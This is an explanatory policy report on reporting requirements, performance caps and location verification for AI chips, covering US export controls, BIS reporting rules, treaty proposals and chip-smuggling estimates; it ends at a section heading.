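# Reporting Requirements and Performance Caps for AI Chips: Feasibility and Precedents

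## What is proposed, and the chips it would cover

Governments could use reporting requirements and performance caps for AI chips to control artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Under a reporting requirement, chip owners tell a regulator how many chips they hold and where. Under a performance cap, a law or the hardware itself limits how fast chips calculate or exchange data. The United States has tried a limited form of each. In October 2022 it barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. In October 2023 a presidential order required companies to report their largest computing clusters, but a new order revoked it in January 2025. Researchers and campaigners have proposed more ambitious versions that would cover the whole world and include chips already sold. They fear that someone will train a dangerous AI system before anyone else can intervene.

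### Chips, clusters and two ways of counting

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example; Google and AMD make others. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early technical design for policing large training runs, distinguishes these chips from gaming graphics cards by how fast they can pass data to one another. Developers need that speed because they train a large model on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, for weeks or months, and the chips must keep exchanging results. A group of chips linked in this way is called a cluster.

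*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them could leave out phones, laptops and cars. But the line between AI chips and consumer chips is less clear than that figure suggests. The paper also notes that some customers have wired gaming cards together to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms.

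Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less calculation per answer, but popular services give a huge number of answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that inference used most of the world's AI computing by early 2024. The same chip can do either job, so a cap on its speed slows a hospital's transcription service as much as it slows a secret training run. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a training run is for a model meant for public benefit or one meant for crime, because, as Shavit points out, both need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

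Each chip also carries firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. Manufacturers can revise firmware after a sale, so several proposals would use updates to try to restrict chips already in use. This would work only if the owners installed the updates.

Two units run through the whole debate, and people often confuse them. FLOP counts arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and so measures the total calculation that went into a model. FLOP/s counts operations per second, and so measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The link between them is simple:

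total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds of running × share of top speed achieved

An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. One H100 at top speed would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold; a thousand would need about four months, and ten thousand about twelve days. Real training runs achieve only part of the top speed, so they take longer. If a cap halved the speed of every chip, an owner could still train the same model by waiting twice as long or buying twice as many chips.

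### Why each half needs the other

Because these factors multiply, most proposals pair caps with visibility into who holds how many chips, and where. A cap on speed alone leaves the other factors uncontrolled, while a regulator who can only count chips could see a dangerous cluster growing but not stop it.

American policy has used reporting requirements and performance caps separately. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. It did not cap the clusters' computing power. The export controls do set performance limits, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that they presuppose an ability to check who is using a chip after its sale, to detect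 diversion through third countries, and to stop buyers from combining many slower chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) argues that disclosure is only voluntary unless it has legal force, and that laws cannot be enforced in practice without it. Inspectors also need to know where each chip is, because otherwise its owner can decline to install the firmware that would restrict it.

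A register of chips would have uses, such as catching smugglers, even if no cap ever followed, but a cap on total computing power probably would not work without some count of the chips.

### The case for regulating hardware

The idea of governing AI through its chips predates the current boom; Sastry and colleagues trace it to work by Hwang in 2018. Shavit developed it into an engineering design for verifying treaties, so that one country could check that another had not secretly trained a forbidden model. In this design, firmware occasionally records what each chip is doing, inspectors examine a sample of the chips, and chip-making countries track every chip so that nobody can build up a stockpile and understate its size. Shavit modelled the design on the inspection of nuclear material, where the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.

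A year later, Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, made the general argument that computing power is the easiest input to AI to govern. The other inputs are data, algorithms and the skilled people who combine them with computing power. They gave four reasons.

Frontier training is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in large buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

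AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip busy with one job also cannot do another at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

It is countable. An inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, which nobody can do with talent.

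Few companies produce advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. A government can therefore cover most of the world's supply by regulating a handful of companies.

The market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and Ansari, writing in April 2026, thinks the period in which so few firms dominate manufacturing is ending about as fast as engineers could develop the more demanding controls. Chips are easy to count once someone has found them, but it is harder to count the operations that went into a particular model, and Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that the field has no fully standard method for doing so. Ansari found that every existing rule with a training threshold relies on companies'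 own reports, and that no government has an independent technical means of checking the figures. The case for hardware is therefore stronger for a chip registry than for a limit on training.

Governments regulate most products by regulating what people do with them. Sastry and colleagues argue that this would be hard with AI models because a single copy runs on little hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and because thieves or rival states could take copies even of models whose makers keep them private. Training a frontier model is the only stage that still requires enough hardware to be conspicuous.

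### Six versions

Proposals that share this reasoning range from domestic registration, the mildest, to an international treaty. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written by the research group Convergence Analysis before the 2024 US election, examines a registration scheme. Manufacturers and later owners would report high-end chips and their transfer to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a probable cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its terms.

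Three other proposals fall between them. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes permanent ceilings on computing power. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025), the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses how societies can speed up defensive technology and suggests an emergency brake for chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a "pause button" that combines eleven existing ideas. The last item in the set is the American export controls.

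| Version | Who is covered | What it limits | When, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Buyers in China and some other countries | Performance of the chips sold to them | From October 2022, revised October 2023; BIS |
| Registration (Convergence Analysis) | Makers and owners of high-end chips | Nothing | Standing rule; BIS |
| Compute ceilings (Aguirre) | Companies that train or host large models | 10²⁷ FLOP behind any output; 10²⁰ FLOP/s in operation | Standing but adjustable; the US first, then an international agency |
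| Soft pause (Buterin) | Computing hardware worldwide | 90–99% of available computing power | One to two years, at a critical period |
| Pause button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Large training runs, and the supply chain behind them | Training above a threshold still to be set | Temporary halt; national regulators or a treaty body |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | All countries, as far as possible | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; chip groups outside monitored sites | Potentially decades; a coalition led by the US and China |

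Only the export controls set limits on individual chips by speed, using a measure that combines operations per second with the bit length of the numbers involved. These limits restrict sales to foreign buyers, so an American company may still buy the fastest chip on the market. The proposals that set limits mostly limit something larger than a chip, such as a training run, a cluster or the world's total stock of chips.

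Aguirre sets ceilings in both FLOP and FLOP/s. The first, 10²⁷ FLOP, exceeded any training run known when he wrote. The second limits how fast a system may run, because he worries as much about a model that thinks thousands of times faster than its overseers as about a large one. Reporting would begin well below the ceilings, at 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is roughly the speed of a thousand H100s at work. The essay's appendixes count every computation that could have changed a given output. A small model that learned from a larger model's answers inherits the larger model's total, and a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's. Trial versions do not count if a human chose to discard them. Enforcement would start with an American request to halt any run above the ceiling. Within about a year, any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" that also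 receives data on the cluster's activity.

The draft treaty's thresholds start a thousand times lower. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training either again would be illegal. Outside monitored facilities, no one could gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit would be a fairly good barrier to prohibited training, since 16 H100s at top speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. It would hardly hinder unmonitored training above the lower threshold, which the same chips could reach in about a week.

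The proposed treaty would also require finding chips already sold, while many plans would track only new ones. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but the proposal's rationale is that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding some. Shavit, by contrast, accepted that governments might never locate the hundreds of thousands of older chips that lacked the necessary security features, so inspectors could not be sure of detecting training runs below a certain size.

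Al Ramiah and colleagues do not set a threshold. They mention 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 10²⁵ FLOP as examples from other people's proposals, and would have an expert panel revise whatever figure governments adopt. Buterin's measure does not need a threshold because it would apply to computing power in general. Windows Central quotes him as seeking the capability to cut the worldwide supply by "~90-99% for 1-2 years at a critical period". Spread evenly, a cut of that size would stretch a four-month training run to roughly 3 to 33 years. It would slow ordinary uses of the hardware just as much, which is presumably why he proposes it only for a short emergency. He thinks the time gained would be valuable because one year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of other work.

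### Is computing power a fair measure of danger?

Aguirre acknowledges that none of these limits measures harm, since compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. A cap on the speed of individual chips is even less direct, because speed is only a rough guide to how much calculation an owner will eventually do.

Critics think the chain is too long, and Sastry and colleagues, who favour hardware governance, give a fair account of their reasons. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and researchers including Shevlane and colleagues hope that direct tests of dangerous abilities will allow better-targeted rules. Bommasani has warned that a later improvement could transform a model while adding little to its compute total. Small specialised systems can also be dangerous, and Shavit gives the example of vision software for terrorist drones. The 2023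 presidential order partly allowed for this problem by setting its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated for two reasons, and people who agree that it is out of date may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. As developers spend more on training, the threshold covers more and more models, including unremarkable ones. For that reason, Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, want the European threshold raised tenfold to 10²⁶ FLOP. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

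Defenders mostly grant the weakness but argue that the alternatives are worse. Al Ramiah and colleagues reply that tests of dangerous abilities can find only the dangers somebody thought to test for, and that a regulator can run them only once a model exists. A regulator can know the size of a planned training run beforehand. They would give capability tests a secondary role. When a new model matches an older one while using less computing power, the panel would lower the threshold accordingly. Aguirre defends his ceilings as a "hard backstop" to legal liability and safety rules, and accepts that unless they are quite low, they will probably not prevent AI powerful enough to do serious damage.

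Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the tightest caps, but they also concede the most, because they do not expect caps to be enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the size of a training run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and that agreements might later also have to cover how people run and refine models. The institute's draft treaty of the following year goes further and restricts research into better algorithms, because the researchers do not believe that limits on hardware can hold without that restriction.

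The objection matters much more for a cap than for a chip registry. A registry hardly depends on using compute as a proxy for danger, because it records who could train a large model and leaves the question of danger for later. A cap depends heavily on that proxy, because it burdens every user of the hardware on the assumption that large amounts of computation and serious danger go together. That assumption is most plausible for the largest training runs and weakens as runs get smaller. This is a reason to favour Aguirre's high ceilings over the treaty's low ones, at least for anyone who does not share the treaty's estimate of the stakes.

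## Reporting who holds which chips

A chip registry records each chip's identity, owner and location. Sellers and owners update it when a chip changes hands, moves or reaches the end of its life. American companies already report some of this information for AI chips, mostly to BIS. These reports do not form a single record, and most are required only when a chip leaves the United States or changes hands abroad.

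### One chip, from factory to scrap

Nvidia designs the H100 and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. One of them would give each chip a unique number, ideally written into the silicon rather than on a removable label, and enter that number in the registry. This step is the easiest to police because so few companies design the chips. Convergence Analysis expected a registration duty for makers to involve only two or three companies.

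BIS already requires chip factories to report every quarter how many advanced AI chips they sold to certain designers, and which models, under *Reporting requirements for "front-end fabricators"* (2025). The reports contain totals, without serial numbers. Factories may also leave out designers on a BIS-approved list, which includes Nvidia, so the H100 need not appear at all. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains BIS's narrower aim, which was to learn more about newer customers who might be passing chips to someone else.

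Nvidia typically makes the first sale to a server builder, which mounts eight H100s in one machine and sells the machine. Invoices from then on list servers rather than individual chips, so the builder has to report which chips went into each server and who bought it. Otherwise, the registry will still list the chips at a warehouse they left months ago.

A cloud company then installs the server and reports the address. It may rent the chip to a different customer every hour, but the registry would show only who owned the chip, not who was using it. American regulators did not try to narrow this gap until November 2026.

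A cloud company might sell a server after a few years, perhaps through a broker abroad. Convergence Analysis found US precedents for requiring domestic organisations to report transfers, mainly in the rules on military equipment, but none for requiring one foreign company to report a sale to another. The US government could impose this requirement by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with US technology, and by threatening to cut off anyone who refused to comply. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to that much surveillance.

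A regulator can check a sale by comparing the seller's report with the buyer's. When an owner moves a server between its own buildings or scraps it, there is only one report. An owner could therefore hide working chips by declaring them destroyed, and the regulator would find out only by asking for the remains or visiting the site.

The registry also needs an opening inventory, since millions of chips are already in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners declare their chips and inspectors count them. Security cameras or features on the chips would then confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart would build the system around chips and treat data centres as secondary, because chips come from a short supply chain that governments can watch, while a secret data centre may be hard to find and new training methods let several distant sites work as one.

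### The American reporting rule

The United States began by requiring reports on computing clusters. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second. BIS started to carry out the order in January 2024 by sending a compulsory survey to companies it had identified, and that September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

Under the proposal, a company would email BIS every quarter if it had acquired a cluster above the threshold, or planned to within six months. It would also have to report training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

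The proposed reporting duty covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. An American cloud company would have had to report a cluster in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company with an identical cluster there would not. The questions were mostly about how companies trained their models, who held the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they guarded them and what safety tests had found. Companies would not have had to list their chips.

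BIS also changed the definition of a cluster by raising the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre. The higher threshold would have left out many older clusters, because Nvidia's standard network for the A100 ran at 200 gigabits per second, while the usual network for its successor, the H100, runs at 400.

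BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. If there were 15 companies, each would spend roughly 330 hours, or about two months of one employee's time. In *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024), the law firm Freshfields expected no significant cost for established AI companies, but thought the larger risk was that BIS would use the reports to design stricter controls later.

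Mayer Brown, another law firm, noted in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) that a company that failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000, or up to a year's imprisonment for whoever was responsible. The fine is about a third of the price of one H100, so only the prison term would deter a company that had spent billions of dollars on a cluster.

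### How many H100s make a reportable cluster

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second depends on how one counts operations. A chip can store each number in 16 bits (binary digits) or in eight. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply, so an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. A feature called sparsity doubles the advertised speed again. If a developer sets half the numbers in each small block to zero, the chip skips them, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them.

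With Nvidia's published peak speeds for the fastest version of the H100, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

| Way of counting | Operations per second, one H100 | H100s needed for 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | about 51,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10¹⁵ | about 25,000 |

So the same legal threshold could mean 25,000 chips or four times as many. The executive order did not say which count to use. The proposed rule settled part of the question by excluding sparsity and counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the industry usually does. (Counting the pair as one would have doubled every figure in the last column.) But the rule did not name a number format, referring only to "integer or floating-point operations" for AI training. Most developers then trained in 16-bit numbers,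 though some had begun to use 8-bit ones.

In September 2024, the month of the proposal, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Its peak speed was about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits, just short of the threshold, but almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. Specialists can get these details wrong too. Freshfields' summary of the proposal misstated the condition as "with sparsity", which would halve the number of chips needed to reach the threshold.

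Export law uses a better unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision, because halving the bit length doubles the speed. TPP also excludes any speedup from sparsity. A reporting rule written in TPP would have avoided most of the ambiguity.

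### Authority over chips that stay at home

BIS could not base this rule on export law, because a sale within the United States, such as one from a distributor in Texas to a data centre in Virginia, is not an export. The agency relied instead on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the armed forces. One section gives officials broad powers to gather information. They may demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where needed to administer the act, and they may use these powers to study how well industry can support national defence.

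BIS therefore had to connect AI clusters with defence. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI, that the armed forces would need the most capable models, and that the government had to know which companies could build such models and how safe the models were. That reasoning fits 15 large technology companies fairly well, but it would be harder to use it to justify a registry that included every university and hospital with a rack of H100s. A power to gather information also would not by itself let BIS limit how fast anyone's chips ran.

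President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, before BIS had made the rule final. Convergence Analysis had considered an executive order the most likely route to a chip registry, because a president could issue one immediately while Congress was deadlocked. But it also warned that BIS was severely underfunded and that only Congress could normally provide more money. The revocation is another reason to prefer a statute, because a registry is useful only if it runs for years without a break. A gap of even a few months leaves every chip's later history in doubt.

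Two bills from 2026 would restore parts of the scheme. PolicySoup's tracking page *H.R. 9477* (2026) describes a House bill that would make certain AI developers report to the Commerce Department. The bill was introduced in June 2026 and sent to committee. A Senate bill, S.5054, would require disclosures about data centres and also deals with their tax breaks, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

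### Export quotas that depend on a count

Export law has the opposite limits. It gives BIS strong powers over chips abroad, because a seller who needs a licence will usually answer questions to get one. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to use those powers to decide how many AI chips each country could have.

The AI Diffusion Rule put countries into three groups. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, the United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, and countries in the bottom group could buy nothing. Countries in the middle group had quotas. A buyer there could import up to 1,700 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, without a licence. Organisations that the United States had not vetted could together buy 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with Washington. A company that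 passed vetting could have up to 320,000.

The vetting process set conditions for data centres. Hogan Lovells (2025) reported that the baseline security obligations for approved companies would start in January 2026, eight months after most of the rule. Large cloud companies from allied countries could qualify once for all their sites if they kept at least three quarters of their AI computing power in allied countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

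Enforcing quotas like these requires counting chips. To know whether a country had used up its quota of 50,000, BIS would have had to add up every exporter's sales and subtract chips that had since left the country. To check the 7% limit, it would have had to know where all of a cloud company's chips were. The rule would in effect have created a partial world registry that included chips exported under licence but not smuggled ones.

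In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it stated that it had never enforced it.

Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* reported in March 2026 that the Trump administration had drafted regulations that would require American permission for almost all exports of AI chips. The scrutiny would depend on how much computing power the buyer wanted. According to TrendForce, which drew on Bloomberg's and Reuters' reports, orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, Nvidia's latest chip at the time, would get a fairly simple review. For one company to own more than 200,000 in one country, that country's government would have to take part, give security commitments and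 make "matching" investments in American AI.

Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis of the leaked draft, predicted that buyers between those sizes would have to disclose the data centre's purpose and business model, the customers renting its chips and even the design of the models running on them. American officials might also visit to inspect servers and read logs. By this account, cloud companies would lose their supply of chips if they refused and their customers' trust if they agreed. Part of this is inferred from how BIS usually works, and a Chinese university may not be neutral about American power. But Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden, also thought the licensing too broad and suspected that the administration wanted leverage over allies.

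Officials withdrew the draft about a week after it leaked. A government website showed the withdrawal on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and an administration official called the discussions preliminary.

### What companies must report now

The November 2026 rule is narrower than either of those plans, but it goes further in covering who uses a chip. Until then, data centres abroad could legally rent computing power to customers who could not have bought the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing is not an export. The new rule places a condition on the chips themselves, so a seller needs a licence if it knows they will go to a data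 centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

"Large" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. The 2024 reporting proposal would have started at 51,000 or 101,000 H100s, depending on the number format. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading work across connected sites. The condition also applies to later holders of the chip, who need a licence if they start serving such customers, even if they had no part in the original export (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). Operators will therefore need to keep their own running count of computing power by customer and a record of who ultimately owns each customer.

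The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Buyers with a headquarters or parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. This reporting condition covers transfers within those countries as well as shipments from the United States, so a Malaysian distributor supplying an American company's local subsidiary may have to report to the US government. This comes close to requiring reports on transfers between foreign companies, for which Convergence Analysis had found no precedent two years earlier.

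Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), a company seeking a licence to sell China the chips that BIS now considers case by case must list remote users in China and seven other places, as well as those whose parent companies are based there. An independent laboratory must also check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

BIS issued the November rule without asking for comments first. It cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS could issue a binding rule on chips abroad that took effect within three days, but it spent more than a year on its proposed reporting questionnaire for chips in the United States and never made it permanent. None of these export rules requires an American company that keeps 100,000 H100s in Texas for its own use to report them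 to anyone.

The European Union has reporting duties for AI models and data centres, but neither produces a count of AI chips or a record of where they go. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Under energy law, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use each year.

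### Cost, trade secrets and a leaked list

Reporting costs the largest owners very little compared with the chips themselves, but the total cost grows with the number of people who must report. The 2024 proposal affected at most 15 companies because its threshold was so high. A registry of every high-end chip would include small laboratories, resellers and second-hand buyers, many of whom have never dealt with BIS, and the agency would have to chase their late reports. A sensible compromise would put most of the work on chipmakers, server builders and cloud companies, which already keep serial numbers for warranties and repairs, and ask small owners only to confirm a transfer.

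Trade secrecy is a more serious objection. A rival who knew how many chips a company had, and how many it planned to buy in the next six months, could estimate the size of its next model and when it might appear. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. However, hackers could still steal the answers.

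BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Its proposal had companies send their notifications by email. A foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy of the complete files would have known where each large cluster was, how powerful it was, who held the most valuable models and how they protected them. Saboteurs could use the addresses, and the descriptions of security could help thieves.

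Losing the addresses would probably do less harm than losing the purchase plans, customer lists and accounts of security measures. A determined government can find most data centres of this size from satellite images, planning records and power connections. The other information is much harder to get elsewhere, and a registry doesn't need it. To follow a chip from owner to owner, a regulator needs its number, its current holder and its site. It could store those three separately and leave the rest to a separate inquiry whose findings fewer people could see. The American schemes mostly requested detailed information about models, customers and security instead, and collected few records of individual chips.

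## Checking where chips are and what they do

A registry contains only what people report. A shell company in Malaysia could truthfully report buying 1,000 H100s, then ship them to China and close. The registry would still list the chips in Malaysia. To catch this, a regulator needs evidence that does not depend on the owner's word. Researchers have found fairly good ways to check where a chip is, though they have rarely tested them against a determined smuggler. They know much less about how to check what a chip is doing.

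### How many chips reach China

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). At roughly $30,000 each, the price of an H100, the chips would have cost about $14 billion. Together they had as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate appears in Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who wrote the center's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen.

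Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, but adding up the more than ten schemes exposed by American indictments and press investigations gives a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models to estimate the rest. The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators never see, which Feldgoise says could be 50% or 90%. If the known schemes came to 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 if investigators missed 50% and 500,000 if they missed 90%. Estimates this uncertain can show that the problem is large, but not whether a new enforcement tool had cut smuggling by a third.

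In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Caro's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts the two statements and argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never needed to know where its chips ended up.

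Most smugglers buy the chips legally first. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000, and the largest go straight into a data centre. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace other likely routes, including purchases by universities and a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a Bloomberg report on a deal that sent $300 million of AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

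Prosecutions have covered only a small part of this. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Conspirators had relabelled some of the chips with the name of an invented company. The $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the estimated two-year total.

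BIS looks for smuggling in trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to buyers abroad. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging is useful only until someone unpacks the server, after which the best source of evidence is the chip itself.

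### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, works because no signal travels faster than light. It needs a chip that can prove its identity and a "landmark" server whose location the regulator knows and trusts. The check has four steps.

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
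2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives.
4. The server checks the signature. Because the number was new, the owner cannot have prepared the answer in advance and stored it somewhere closer.

The signal has to travel both ways, so half the elapsed time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

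distance ≤ signal speed × time ÷ 2

Suppose an owner says a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A server in neighbouring Singapore sends the chip a challenge and gets the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds by fibre. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would take about 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

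The reply shows only that the chip is somewhere within the circle, which includes Singapore, much of Sumatra and part of southern Thailand as well as Johor. The true distance is probably well under 1,000 kilometres, because the chip takes time to sign the number and internet traffic rarely follows the shortest route.

A slow reply proves little about where a chip is. If the answer took 30 milliseconds, the limit would be 3,000 kilometres, and the circle would include Hainan and Guangzhou. But the chip might still be in Johor, behind a congested connection. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive faster than physics allows. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near where its owner says it is, but can't prove that it has been moved. A regulator would treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to investigate.

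That asymmetry matters less for export controls than for other uses. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne think that finding a chip anywhere in the world still poses several unsolved difficulties. But they think the narrower problem of proving that a chip is not in a forbidden country is probably worth tackling as soon as possible.

The method's estimated precision is between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm. A regulator can narrow the circle in which a chip might be located by assuming that signals travel at the usual speed of internet traffic, which is slower than light in fibre because of detours and congestion. However, an owner with a private fibre line can send signals faster than that. If the regulator assumed half the speed of light in fibre, a 10-millisecond reply would appear to place the chip within 500 kilometres when it could be 1,000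 kilometres away. Assuming the full speed of light in fibre is safer for catching smugglers, although it gives a larger circle.

Larger circles are a problem near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a landmark server there would need a reply within about two milliseconds to rule China out. Signing the number could take the chip much of that time. The regulator would have to put servers very close to the data centres it wanted to check, perhaps in the same building.

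Satellite positioning is far more precise, to within about 3 to 100 metres, but its signals often do not reach inside a data centre. They are also easy to fake, and Brass and Aarne note that equipment costing about $200 is enough. Locating a chip from nearby phone masts and wifi routers would be accurate to a few hundred metres in cities, but it would usually require adding an antenna, and people can manipulate those signals too.

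The timing method has two weaknesses that better servers would not fix. It cannot locate a chip that has no power, so a regulator could not track the chip while it sat in a warehouse or shipping container, which is when most diversion happens. And a signature proves only that something holding the chip's key replied, so the method works only if nobody can copy the key.

### From a demonstration to a working system

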